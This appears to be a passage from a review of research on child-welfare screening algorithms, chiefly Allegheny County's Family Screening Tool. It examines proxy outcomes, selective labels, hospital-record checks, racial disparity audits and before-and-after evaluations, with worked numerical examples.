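### Removal as a stand-in for maltreatment

The tests so far compare the model's predictions with removals, and a removal is partly the agency's own decision. Suppose a county's north and south offices each handle 100 referrals, and 20 children in each group are being maltreated. Staff at the north office are quick to go to court, and 10 children enter foster care. Staff at the south office look harder for relatives who can help, and only 5 children enter foster care. A model trained on these records would estimate a 10% risk for families in the north and 5% in the south, although the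 children are in equal danger. Testing it on held-out cases wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those cases reflect the same offices' habits. The model would appear perfectly calibrated, even with more years of data.

Allegheny County had sensible reasons for choosing to predict removal. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that removal is a severe outcome, and that its severity makes it depend less on the quirks of individual workers. They also tested what this choice leaves out. Using 46,544 Allegheny referrals made between 2010 and 2014, before the AFST, they trained one model to predict removal and another to predict whether the screener would investigate. For each model, they then took the quarter of investigated cases it ranked highest and measured precision, the share of these cases in which a given outcome occurred.

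The model trained on removals was much better at finding removals, but the model that imitated screeners was substantially better at finding cases in which an investigator substantiated the allegation or the county offered the family services. Screeners were apparently responding to kinds of risk that rarely end in foster care. This doesn't prove that they were better at recognising maltreatment, because substantiation and services are also agency decisions. But what a model is trained to predict changes which families score highest, and a county that followed a removal score closely could neglect families it might help without separating them.

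De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a model that learns from screeners' decisions where they seem to agree consistently, and from recorded removals in other cases. On the Allegheny data, it found more of the substantiated cases and the families offered services, and still predicted removal well. However, screeners may agree because they share a prejudice. In a simulation based on hospital emergency patients, every simulated expert turned away all the women. The combined model learned this bias, and its AUC fell to 0.60, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on outcomes alone.

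### Outcomes that nobody observed

The AFST estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates. Researchers can observe that outcome only for families the county did investigate, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 referrals involve a parent with an old drug conviction. In 40 of them the caller describes something alarming, so the screeners investigate, and 20 of the children enter foster care. In the other 60 the caller has little to report, and the screeners close the referral. If they had investigated those as well, 6 more children would have entered foster care. The right estimate for a parent with this record is therefore 26%, but the rate among investigated families is 50%. A model that uses the conviction but not the caller's story will estimate the risk at 50%, and a test on investigated families will confirm that figure. A model can also underestimate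 risk if screeners habitually close a type of referral that involves danger.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, developed a way to estimate missing outcomes of this kind. They worked on the reverse of the AFST's problem, estimating what would have happened to investigated families if the county had not investigated them. Removal requires an investigation, so they used a new referral within six months as the outcome instead.

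Their method has three steps. They first use the closed referrals to build a model of r, the chance of a new referral if nobody investigates. They then estimate p, the chance that staff investigate a call like this one. Finally they combine the two for each call:

estimate = r + (1 − T) ÷ (1 − p) × (Y − r)

T is 1 if the county investigated and 0 if it closed the call, and Y is 1 if a new referral followed. For an investigated family, the second part is zero, so the estimate is r. For a closed call, the second part corrects r using the observed outcome, with extra weight for kinds of calls that staff rarely close.

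Suppose four similar calls each have r = 0.2 and p = 0.75. Staff investigate three and close one, and the closed one leads to a new referral. Its estimate is 0.2 + (1 ÷ 0.25) × 0.8 = 3.4, and the other three stay at 0.2. The average is 1, because the one family whose outcome without an investigation is known stands in for all four. An average from only four calls is unreliable, but over thousands of calls the errors largely cancel out. The method is called doubly robust because the average will be about right if at least one of r and p comes from a sound model.

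Coston and colleagues applied this to more than 30,000 Allegheny calls. They compared a conventional model, trained on all calls regardless of the county's response, with one trained to estimate risk without an investigation. The conventional model did better on the standard test but worse on the corrected one. It had underestimated the risk to families whom an investigation had helped, because their improvement made them look low-risk in the training data. If the county had investigated the half of calls that the conventional model ranked highest, it would have left nearly half of the cases that ended in foster care uninvestigated. Using the other model's ranking, it would have investigated 73% of them.

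Neither model is the AFST, whose developers dropped re-referral as a target in 2018. The better one had an AUC of only 0.62 when the researchers used it to predict removal. The lesson for the AFST is that a standard test can pick the wrong model. A similar correction could estimate how many closed referrals would have led to removal, but only if the files contain everything that influenced both the screener's choice and the outcome. Nobody can verify that assumption from the data, though it is more plausible for Coston and colleagues because they had the type of allegation and the workers' own ratings of danger. In the example of the drug convictions, the correction would fail if the caller's alarming details never reached the database. It would also fail for any type of call that screeners always close, because those calls would have no known outcomes to reweight.

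### Checks against injuries and deaths

One way around the proxy problem is to look for harm in records that child-protection staff didn't create. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues linked 47,305 children referred in Allegheny County between April 2010 and May 2016 to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They compared the 5% of children with the highest risk scores to the 50% with the lowest.

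| Hospital visits per 100 children | Highest-risk 5% | Lowest-risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cancer | no association with the score | no association with the score |

The model was built to predict court orders, but children with high scores also had about three times as many injury visits and ten times as many visits for abuse injuries. All the referrals came before the county began using the AFST, so the scores could not have influenced how anyone treated these children. The cancer comparison was a placebo test, because high scorers might also have had more cancer visits if they had been sicker in general or easier to find in the hospital's records. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports a similar check in San Diego County that also found no link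 between risk scores and medical visits unrelated to maltreatment.

This is the best evidence that the AFST tracks harm to children and not only the habits of caseworkers and judges, but it is not conclusive. Nearly every child with cancer goes to a hospital, whereas a poor family without a regular doctor may take a child to the emergency room with a sprain that a richer family would treat elsewhere. That could explain part of the gap in all injuries, though less of the gap in abuse injuries. A doctor who knows that a family has a history with child protection may also be quicker to suspect abuse. Most children with high scores had no abuse injury on record, and there were only two visits for abuse per 100 children. Testing whether children suffer fewer injuries when workers can see the scores requires an experiment.

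In Colorado, Vaithianathan and colleagues looked at 432 children who suffered a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident more than 60 days after a referral that the model had scored. The gap was meant to avoid counting the same incident twice. About 27% of the cases had an earlier score of 19 or 20, a range that covers a tenth of referrals in the region, and only 5.8% had scored in the bottom quarter. Comparing the 27% with a tenth somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the researchers used the highest score when a child had several earlier referrals, and children who were referred often had more chances to reach 19. The result is still consistent with the hospital study, and a child's death doesn't depend on a caseworker's opinion.

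### Models that failed in research

Other child-welfare models have done much worse, and some never got beyond the research stage. In the Medicaid study that cited the AFST's AUC, a model used only health-insurance claims to try to identify maltreatment among children aged ten and under. It flagged 98.5% of the maltreated children, but also 90.5% of the others. Its AUC was 0.62.

The largest failure was in England, where What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, worked with four local authorities and published its results in September 2020. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) describes 24 models that predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a case closed without action would return within a year and become more serious. The models used text from social workers' reports and assessments. Before starting, the researchers set a minimum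 of 0.65 for average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cutoffs, and none of the models reached it.

Ten of the models had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers dismissed this as an "easy win", because most children were not at risk and the models could identify many of those children. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reported that the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and that six in ten of their warnings were wrong. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 children were at risk, a model would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss the other 40 at risk. It would classify 945 of the 1,000 correctly, while a model that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly.

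The English results do not show that the AFST is equally poor, or that the American tools would have passed the same test. The English threshold of 0.65 was strict for such rare outcomes. Only about 35% of Douglas County children with the very highest score enter foster care, so that county's tool would almost certainly fall short too. The English researchers set a standard for models that can pick out individual children, and no child-welfare model described here comes near it. The American developers claim only that their scores sort families into groups with very different risks, and the evidence supports them. The amount of data may also matter. Hall and colleagues found that models built on larger samples tended to perform better, and Clayton and colleagues thought that more cases might improve just over half of theirs.

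*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) recommends moving away from predictive algorithms in child welfare, a more sweeping conclusion based on much less data. The researchers studied up to 277 families at an agency in the American Midwest and tried to predict which children would not return to their parents. They used two standard risk assessments, one filled in by parents and the other by caseworkers, and the topics in caseworkers' notes. The best model based on the assessments was right 86.4% of the time overall but identified only 16.7% of the children who did not go home. A model based on the notes identified 35.7%.

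The sample is too small to support that. The percentages and sample sizes imply that the assessment model was tested on six families whose children did not go home and identified one of them, while the notes model identified five of 14. The task was also quite different from screening. These families had already been investigated and had received months of help, and the parents who filled in the questionnaires wanted their children back. The study is better evidence against using those questionnaires to predict reunification than against scoring referrals from administrative records.

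Inconsistencies in caseworkers' records could affect the AFST more directly. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,000 cases from Washington State, where caseworkers filled in a standard form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and also wrote notes. The two often disagreed. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk from it 31.5% of the time. When the notes indicated that a child could protect themselves, the form recorded at least a moderate risk on that point 45% of the time. These figures measure disagreement rather than accuracy, since the same worker produced both accounts and either could be wrong.

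Saxena and colleagues also found that the rating for a parent's cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. A parent who distrusts caseworkers may be uncooperative without being dangerous, so the form partly measures how well the parent and caseworker got along. The AFST doesn't use this form, but its inputs include a family's past dealings with child protection, which caseworkers' impressions helped shape. If an investigator once opened a case on Ruth mainly because she was hostile at the door, that case could still raise her household's score years later.

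## Racial disparity in the score itself: audits and simulations

The AFST doesn't use race, but it does use records that are more common for Black families in the county. About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, yet more than half of its referrals involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. A model that doesn't use race can therefore give Black children higher scores on average. Two groups of researchers measured this difference by studying the scores separately from the workers who use them.

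### If the AFST decided alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) simulated a county that let the first version of the AFST make its screening decisions. They took referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 that the county could choose whether to investigate, and applied a rule that investigated those scoring 15 or more and closed the rest. The software labelled scores of 15 to 20 as high risk, and workers told the researchers that they read this label as a recommendation to investigate. The researchers compared the rule's results with the decisions workers had made with the tool's help. Their main measure was the gap in screen-in rates, meaning the percentage of Black children screened in for investigation minus the percentage of White children.

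In April 2022, just before the paper was due to appear at a conference, the county told the researchers that their data had problems and sent them a better set. The old identifiers sometimes made one child appear as several, and the new data also had a better marker for families with an open case, whom the AFST could not affect. The number of records, each covering one child in one referral, fell from 51,750 to 35,697. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with the new data.

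| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| AFST alone: Black and White children screened in | 71.0% and 51.0% (gap 20.0) | 67.9% and 50.0% (gap 17.9) |
| Workers using the AFST | 61.8% and 52.8% (gap 9.0) | 50.2% and 43.1% (gap 7.1) |
| Workers before the AFST | 52.5% and 41.2% (gap 11.3) | 50.5% and 42.7% (gap 7.8) |
| Accurate decisions: AFST alone, workers using it | 51.0%, 46.5% | 48.4%, 50.4% |

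The main finding held. The racial gap would have been 17.9 percentage points if the AFST had decided alone, compared with 7.1 under the workers' decisions. But there was no longer an apparent rise of about ten points in the overall screen-in rate after the tool was introduced.

The correction also weakens one reason for choosing a cutoff of 15. Cheng and colleagues picked it partly because the rule would then select about as many children for investigation as the workers did. In the corrected data, the rule would select about 59% of Black and White children, while the workers selected about 47%, so a stricter cutoff would have been a closer match. The result probably still holds. The AFST marked the referrals with the highest removal scores for mandatory investigation, which covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children. Investigating only those children would still have left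 a gap of 11.7 points.

The AFST was more accurate than the workers in the original data but slightly less accurate in the corrected data. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision to close the referral as accurate if neither happened. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate.

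The measure was poor anyway. The original paper's breakdown by score implies that only about a fifth of the children had either outcome, so a county that closed every referral would have been "accurate" nearly 80% of the time. The measure also compares the rule's hypothetical decisions with what happened after the workers' real ones, which is another case of the selective labels problem.

### How workers explained the smaller gap

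Compared with the rule, workers investigated 17.7 fewer of every 100 Black children and 6.9 fewer of every 100 White children. But in the original data they also investigated many Black children whom the rule would not have selected for investigation, and closed referrals about many White children whom it would have selected.

In July 2021 the researchers watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work, showed them figures on the disparities and asked about them. Six screeners and three supervisors said that the AFST scores families with long county records too high and families with short ones too low. In one case, a judge had referred the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had many past referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and its score was 20. The screener wanted to close the referral because an investigation could not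 help a child in custody. In another case, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined drugs, young children, a recent truancy report and untreated dental problems.

Black families tend to have longer county records, so a screener who discounts those records will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. Several workers said they never considered race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Five screeners did consider whether racial bias had shaped the report itself. One was reviewing the case of a fifteen-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The screener believed the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was White.

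These explanations are plausible, but the thirteen people were explaining decisions from three to five years earlier, and the county had since replaced the first version of the tool. The researchers had also just shown them a flattering result. Another possible explanation is that anyone who follows a score only loosely will tend to have a smaller racial gap than the score does. A screener who tossed a coin would investigate half of each group and have no gap, but the decisions would be useless. Cheng and colleagues therefore show that the workers' decisions were more equal than the score, but not that they were better. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the reduction was in unwarranted disparities and how much was in disparities that reflected real differences in risk.

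### What changes when the designers choose differently

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined where the differences in scores come from. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) used county records of referrals from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of the model the county was using in 2021. The auditors recalculated the scores under different rules and retrained the model without certain data. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues explain in a plain-language summary that the results therefore show what the tool would have done with old referrals.

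They first tested the rule that the screener sees only the highest score in the household. A screener who saw only the alleged victim's score would see Owen's 12 instead of Leah's 18. If the software showed each child's own score, similar shares of Black and non-Black children would fall at every level except 1 and 20. Under the county's rule, the high-risk protocol would apply to 33% of Black households and 20% of others. The audit, like the county, counts a household as Black if the records list at least one member as Black. Black households also score higher than other households of the same size, so having more children doesn't fully explain their higher scores.

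The county has a reasonable argument for considering the scores of every child in a referral, not just the alleged victim's. Staff already had to assess every child before the AFST existed, and the tool's documentation describes the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim as "somewhat arbitrary". A screener who saw only that child's score might miss danger to another. But the developers mostly tested the AFST on individual children, whereas screeners use it on households. When the auditors measured its performance by household, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences. The published tests may therefore overstate how well the tool works in practice.

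The auditors next tested which databases the model should draw on. In 27% of Black households, someone had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households. When the auditors retrained the model without these records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of the affected households that it labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. The auditors also found that, among people who matched on every other input, scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a record of public behavioural health care. That can raise a 15 to an 18, enough to trigger the high-risk protocol. Leaving out the behavioural health data changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

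The auditors also tested inputs that a family can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail. This was true of 65% of Black households and 40% of others. A jail stay counts even if it was decades ago and never led to a conviction. Without these inputs, the AUC was again 0.737. In referrals that listed five or more people, the full model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the inputs that can't change reduced that gap from 17.4 points to 15.6.

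So the county could have dropped some of the most contested data without lowering the AUC much, but the scores would have remained very unequal. Removing the permanent markers closed only about a tenth of the gap among large households, presumably because other inputs, such as past referrals, carry much of the same information. The AUC also averages over the whole ranking, so it could fall by only 0.002 even if performance changed more near the top, where the high-risk protocol applies. The audit doesn't establish whether children in the households the model flagged were in more danger than other children.

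### Why the auditors call these choices policy

The auditors' argument rests on model multiplicity, which means that several different models can predict about equally well. If a model with jail records and a model without them are equally accurate, the county can't use accuracy to choose between them. It has to decide whether an old jail stay should count against a parent indefinitely, which is a question about how to treat people. Residents could object if an official proposed a written rule that it should, but in the AFST that rule took effect when the developers kept a variable in the model. Gerchick and colleagues say that this can make designers "shadow policymakers".

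Some of the choices had little technical basis. The first version's developers called their threshold for selecting inputs "rather arbitrary" and said they chose it by trial and error. Yet that threshold could determine whether a family's past use of public benefits affected its chance of being investigated.

The auditors are right about this, even when one model is more accurate than another. Somebody still has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up, as Douglas County's developers did when they chose LASSO. The auditors asked Allegheny County for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no reply when they published.

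### Comparing the tool with people who don't have it

County officials called the Carnegie Mellon team's research "hypothetical" and pointed out that social workers can always override the tool, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise call Cheng and colleagues' exercise "purely theoretical", because the AFST was not designed to work without human supervision. They argue that policymakers need to know whether decisions are more or less equal with the tool than without it. Allegheny's screeners had no assessment tool before the AFST, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, so the answer in Allegheny may not apply to the many agencies that already use a manual one.

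This reply is correct for a county deciding whether to adopt the AFST as it stands. But a county that wants to cut its screening staff, or make the defaults harder to override, needs to know what the model would do alone. Cheng and colleagues ran their simulation partly because critics feared that an agency might one day automate screening to save money. The high-risk protocol is already a partial step toward automation. But staff followed its default in only 61% of the referrals marked for automatic screen-in between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

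Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the racial gap in screening narrowed by about three points after the AFST was introduced, which seems to conflict with the simulation. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a GroupLens blog post about the research, Stapleton asks how an algorithm with more unequal recommendations could lead workers to make less unequal decisions. To see how, suppose a hypothetical county receives referrals about 100 Black families and 100 White families, and the model gives a high score to 60 of the Black families and 40 of the White ones.

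| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 60 (60 high scorers, 0 low scorers) | 40 (40 high, 0 low) | 20 |
| Workers without the score | 52 (36 high, 16 low) | 38 (20 high, 18 low) | 14 |
| Workers with the score | 48 (36 high, 12 low) | 42 (24 high, 18 low) | 6 |

Without the score, the workers investigate Black families more often than White families with similar records: 60% versus 50% of those who would score high, and 40% versus 30% of those who would score low. Once they can see the scores, they investigate 60% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers in both groups. They investigate four more White families and four fewer Black families, so the total stays at 90. The gap between the groups falls from 14 investigations to 6, although the gap in the model's recommendations is 20.

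The same score could also have widened the gap. If workers had followed it closely, investigating 90% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers, they would have investigated 58 Black families and 42 White families, a gap of 16 instead of 14. The effect of an unequal score therefore depends on how unequal decisions were before and how closely workers follow the score. Neither a simulation of the model alone nor an audit of its design can measure that effect.

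Even the gap of 6 is fair only if children in high-scoring families are in more danger. If some Black families score high because the police jailed a relative for something they would have overlooked in a White neighbourhood, workers who treat all families with the same score alike would still investigate too many of those Black families.

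## Decisions before and after the tools arrived

When a county starts using a tool, it already has records of the decisions staff made without it. Researchers can compare these with later decisions to measure how screeners behave once they can see the score, which a simulation of the score alone leaves out. But other things change over the same years, which makes the comparison harder. In Allegheny County, the opioid crisis was hitting mainly White communities, and at the end of 2014 Pennsylvania widened both its legal definition of child abuse and the list of professionals who must report it.

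The difference-in-differences method deals with part of this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose a county investigates 50% of its referrals before it adopts a tool and 44% afterwards, while the rate in a neighbouring county without the tool falls from 40% to 38%. If whatever lowered the neighbour's rate had the same effect in both places, the first county's rate would have fallen to 48% anyway, so the tool accounts for a fall of 4 points, not 6. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two rates would have moved together without the tool. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years, often with an event study, which estimates the difference separately for each quarter or year.

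### The racial gap in investigations

Rittenhouse and colleagues used this method to study the AFST's effect on racial disparities. They examined 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, mostly about neglect. The county could choose whether to investigate each one. It introduced the AFST for all such referrals at once, leaving no comparison group without the tool, so they compared referrals that involved at least one Black child with referrals that involved White children and no Black children. This design can show whether the tool affected the two groups differently, but not whether it raised or lowered the number of investigations.

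Before the AFST, the county screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often. Afterwards, the gap was smaller by 3.3 points, or 31%. Part of the original gap reflected differences in the referrals, such as the type of allegation, the type of reporter and the children's ages. Among referrals that matched on these and on the risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points afterwards.

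The change was largest among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where a gap of about 9 points shrank by 6. Most of these referrals fall under the high-risk protocol. A likely explanation is that staff had been closing more of the high-scoring referrals about White families, so a default that applied to everyone raised the rate for White families more.

The average of 3.3 points combines years with different results. In the yearly event study, the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then rebounded. The reduction lasted only among the high-scoring referrals.

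The county's own evaluators, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, saw a trend that could undermine the result. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. The share of children screened in had been falling before the AFST, and falling faster for Black children. After the launch, the decline largely stopped, most noticeably for Black children. If the earlier trend had continued, the racial gap would have narrowed without any tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues had more than six years of earlier data and saw no consistent trend in the gap. The longer record makes their reading more believable, but their quarterly estimates are noisy and the objection isn't settled.

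The two teams also disagree about what else changed in 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change to screening at the launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several, including the new rules on field screens. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, also took on a larger role in recommending decisions. The 3.3 points therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and these other changes.

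Other counts of the same county's decisions also show the gap narrowing, but by different amounts. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's unadjusted figures, which count children instead of referrals, it fell by about 2 points, from 9.4 to 7.4. In the corrected data that the county sent to Stapleton and colleagues, it fell by only 0.7 points. The counts use different periods and exclusions, so none of these figures is wrong, but 3.3 is not a precise number.

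### Separating unwarranted disparity from risk

A gap in investigation rates could reflect real differences in danger, so Baron and colleagues, a group of economists, developed a measure of unwarranted disparity that compares Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

Suppose a county receives referrals about 100 Black and 100 White children. If it left them all at home, 20 of the Black children and 10 of the White children would be maltreated. The county investigates 80% of the endangered Black children and 40% of the other Black children, for a total of 48 investigations. For White children the rates are 70% and 30%, for a total of 34. The raw gap is 14 points. If the county had treated White children as it treated Black children, it would have investigated 44 of them, so 4 of the 14 points come from the difference in risk and the other 10 are unwarranted.

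Because of the selective labels problem, nobody knows which children would have been maltreated at home. If workers receive cases at random, researchers can estimate the missing numbers from the most lenient workers, who leave nearly every child at home. Allegheny's screeners don't appear to receive referrals at random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues could calculate only a range. They estimate that the unwarranted disparity in screening was roughly 9 to 10 points before the AFST and 6 to 7 points after it, with the largest reduction again among high scorers.

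This is better evidence of fairness than the raw gap, but it depends on a proxy. Rittenhouse and colleagues treat a child as at risk if the child would have entered foster care within six months of being left at home. If courts remove Black children more readily in the same circumstances, Black children will look riskier than they are, and some unfair treatment will count as warranted. Baron and colleagues instead used a new investigation within six months. Rittenhouse and colleagues report similar results with that measure, though it also depends on who gets reported and whom the county investigates.

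The measure also shows a limit to what a screening tool can be expected to do. In Michigan, Baron and colleagues found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Screeners accounted for at most 19% of that disparity, and the rest arose from investigators' later decisions.

### The effect on removals

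The AFST can affect removals only by changing which families staff investigate, but Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate a large effect. They counted the referrals after which any child entered foster care within three months. This time they had abuse referrals as a comparison group, because the county must investigate those whatever the score. The table shows how the numbers changed after the launch, without adjusting for differences between the referrals.

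| Change in removals per 100 referrals | Black children | White children | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect referrals, where staff use the AFST | −1.39 | +0.47 | −1.86 |
| Abuse referrals, which the county always investigates | +0.28 | +0.49 | −0.22 |

The gap narrowed by 1.64 points more among the neglect referrals, mostly because fewer Black children entered foster care. With adjustments, the estimate is 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier 3.5-point gap.

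That estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 3.5 points to no narrowing. The county had also deleted its abuse referrals from before 2015, so the comparison had only 19 months of data from before the launch. A simpler comparison that ignores the abuse referrals gives a much more precise estimate, a narrowing of 1.9 points, but that estimate would include the effect of anything else besides the AFST that reduced removals of Black children in those years.

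The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Only about 9% of investigated neglect referrals led to a removal within three months. If the AFST had reduced the gap in investigations by 3.3 points, and the affected families had been typical, the gap in removals would have shrunk by about 0.3 points. To shrink it by 1.7 points, the AFST must have changed which families staff investigated far more than it changed how many. That is possible, since the tool was meant to redirect investigations towards families at higher risk. But in Michigan screeners caused less than a fifth of the unwarranted disparity in foster care, so it would be surprising if a screening tool in Pennsylvania had removed half the gap there. The result needs confirmation from another county before anyone relies on it.

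### What the error rates count

A county can narrow a racial gap by making worse decisions about one group, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared mistakes before and after the launch.

| Per 100 neglect referrals | White children, before and after | Black children, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives: screened out, then foster care within six months | 1.5, 1.2 | 3.0, 2.7 |
| False positives: screened in, no foster care within six months | 37.0, 35.6 | 42.8, 41.2 |
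| False positives: screened in, nothing substantiated | 21.7, 17.8 | 24.8, 20.2 |

Every figure fell, and Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the AFST reduced disparities while improving decisions for both groups.

These figures are labeled false positive and false negative rates, but they appear to be shares of all referrals. A false positive rate is normally the share of families not needing an investigation who got one. The county investigated 44% of these referrals, and most investigations led to no removal. If the second row gave a share of investigations, it would be around 90%.

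This matters because false positives, counted as a share of all referrals, fall whenever a county investigates fewer families, even if it chooses them at random. After the launch, the county investigated about 4 fewer of every 100 referrals involving Black children, but false positives by the foster-care measure fell by only 1.6 per 100. If both figures cover the same referrals, investigations that led to foster care fell by about 2.4 per 100, so an investigation of a Black family had become less likely to end in a removal. That may be good for the families, but it isn't a sign that screeners had become better at predicting removals. The substantiation measure is more favourable, since false positives by that measure fell by 4.6 per 100, slightly more than investigations did.

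Among families with scores of 18 to 20, false positives rose by the foster-care measure, as expected when the default is to investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefits probably outweigh this increase, because staff missed fewer severe cases in the same group and made fewer needless investigations of families with lower scores. They also see no clear reason why an investigation would hurt a high-risk child more, though it may do more harm when a family has already been investigated several times. By the substantiation measure, false positives fell in every risk group.

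Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who built the tool, still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in a data analytics consulting company. The article reports its weak points, including the rebound, but nobody without a stake in the tool has yet repeated the analysis.

### Whose investigations became more accurate

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, both then at Stanford University, evaluated the AFST for the county and had not helped build it. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case, or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. They considered a decision to close a referral accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days.

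The share of decisions to investigate that were accurate rose from 42.9% to 46.6%. Nearly all of the gain was for White children, for whom the share rose from 39.3% to 46.4%. For Black children it was 47.3% before and 47.5% after. The evaluators estimated that the county investigated about 24 more children a month with good reason, almost all of them White. Roughly 11 more children a month, about two thirds of them Black, were reported again after the county closed their referrals, though this increase could be due to chance.

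Part of the improvement wore off. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also fitted separate trend lines to the monthly figures from before and after the launch, a method called interrupted time series analysis. Accuracy jumped by about 10 points at the launch and then declined by about half a point a month.

These results are more consistent with a narrower racial gap than with better decisions for everyone. Before the AFST, more than 60% of investigations of White children were inaccurate by this measure, and the tool seems to have helped staff better choose which White families to investigate. The flat figure for Black children is harder to interpret because "further action" is an investigator's decision. If investigators are quicker to open cases on Black families, the 47% overstated accuracy from the start.

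The county also wanted screeners to become more consistent with one another. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince looked at the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period and found no significant change in how much they differed in accuracy or in the share of children they screened in. They warn that 11 people may be too few to detect a change. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, among 29 screeners, the racial gap in each person's decisions varied much less after the launch, and the most extreme gaps disappeared.

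The two teams measured different things, so both could be right. But Rittenhouse and colleagues included anyone with at least 20 referrals in each period. A screener who handles ten referrals about Black children and ten about White children, and treats them alike, could easily show a 20-point gap by luck. If some screeners handled more referrals in the later period, the spread would shrink even if nobody's judgment had changed. The evidence that the AFST made screeners more consistent is therefore weak.

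### The second evaluation and the pandemic

The county commissioned another evaluation after it switched to the LASSO model. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared about 20,000 children referred after late October 2019 with children referred before the county had any tool. More than three years separated the two periods. The pandemic began less than five months into the second, closing schools, whose staff make many of the reports, and changing how much time families spent at home.

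After adjustments for these and other differences, the county was about 2 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral than before the tool. Most of the rise came from referrals under the high-risk protocol. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by a third. The share of investigated Black children who entered foster care in that time fell from 8.7% to 5.0%, and the share of investigated White children fell from 7.3% to 5.9%.

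Removals also fell by a third after abuse referrals, where the score plays no part in the decision to investigate, so something other than the model was probably reducing removals across the county. The evaluators acknowledge that changes in policy and practice may explain at least part of the fall.

Their best evidence for the tool concerns the referrals that staff closed. Children in those referrals became 41% less likely to return within 180 days in a new referral that led the county to open a case. This is what one would expect if screeners were overlooking fewer serious problems. There was no similar fall after abuse referrals.

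Among families the county did investigate, the same chance rose by 34%. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince interpret this as a sign of accuracy, because it suggests that the tool had picked out families with lasting problems. But elsewhere in the evaluation they write that effective investigations and services should make such returns less common. This outcome can't be used to judge the tool, because either a rise or a fall would count in its favour. The evidence supports nothing stronger than their overall conclusion that the tool and the policies around it "modestly improved a range of outcomes".

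### A score that appeared only in the morning

Before-and-after comparisons would be less vulnerable to other changes if, in the same office and week, some staff had a score and others did not. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large county in the western United States where a software limitation created roughly this situation. The county introduced a tool similar to the AFST in December 2021. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met to screen referrals, with about 15 minutes for each. The system could display the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The display included a colour from green to red, but the county set no default decision and told teams to deliberate as before.

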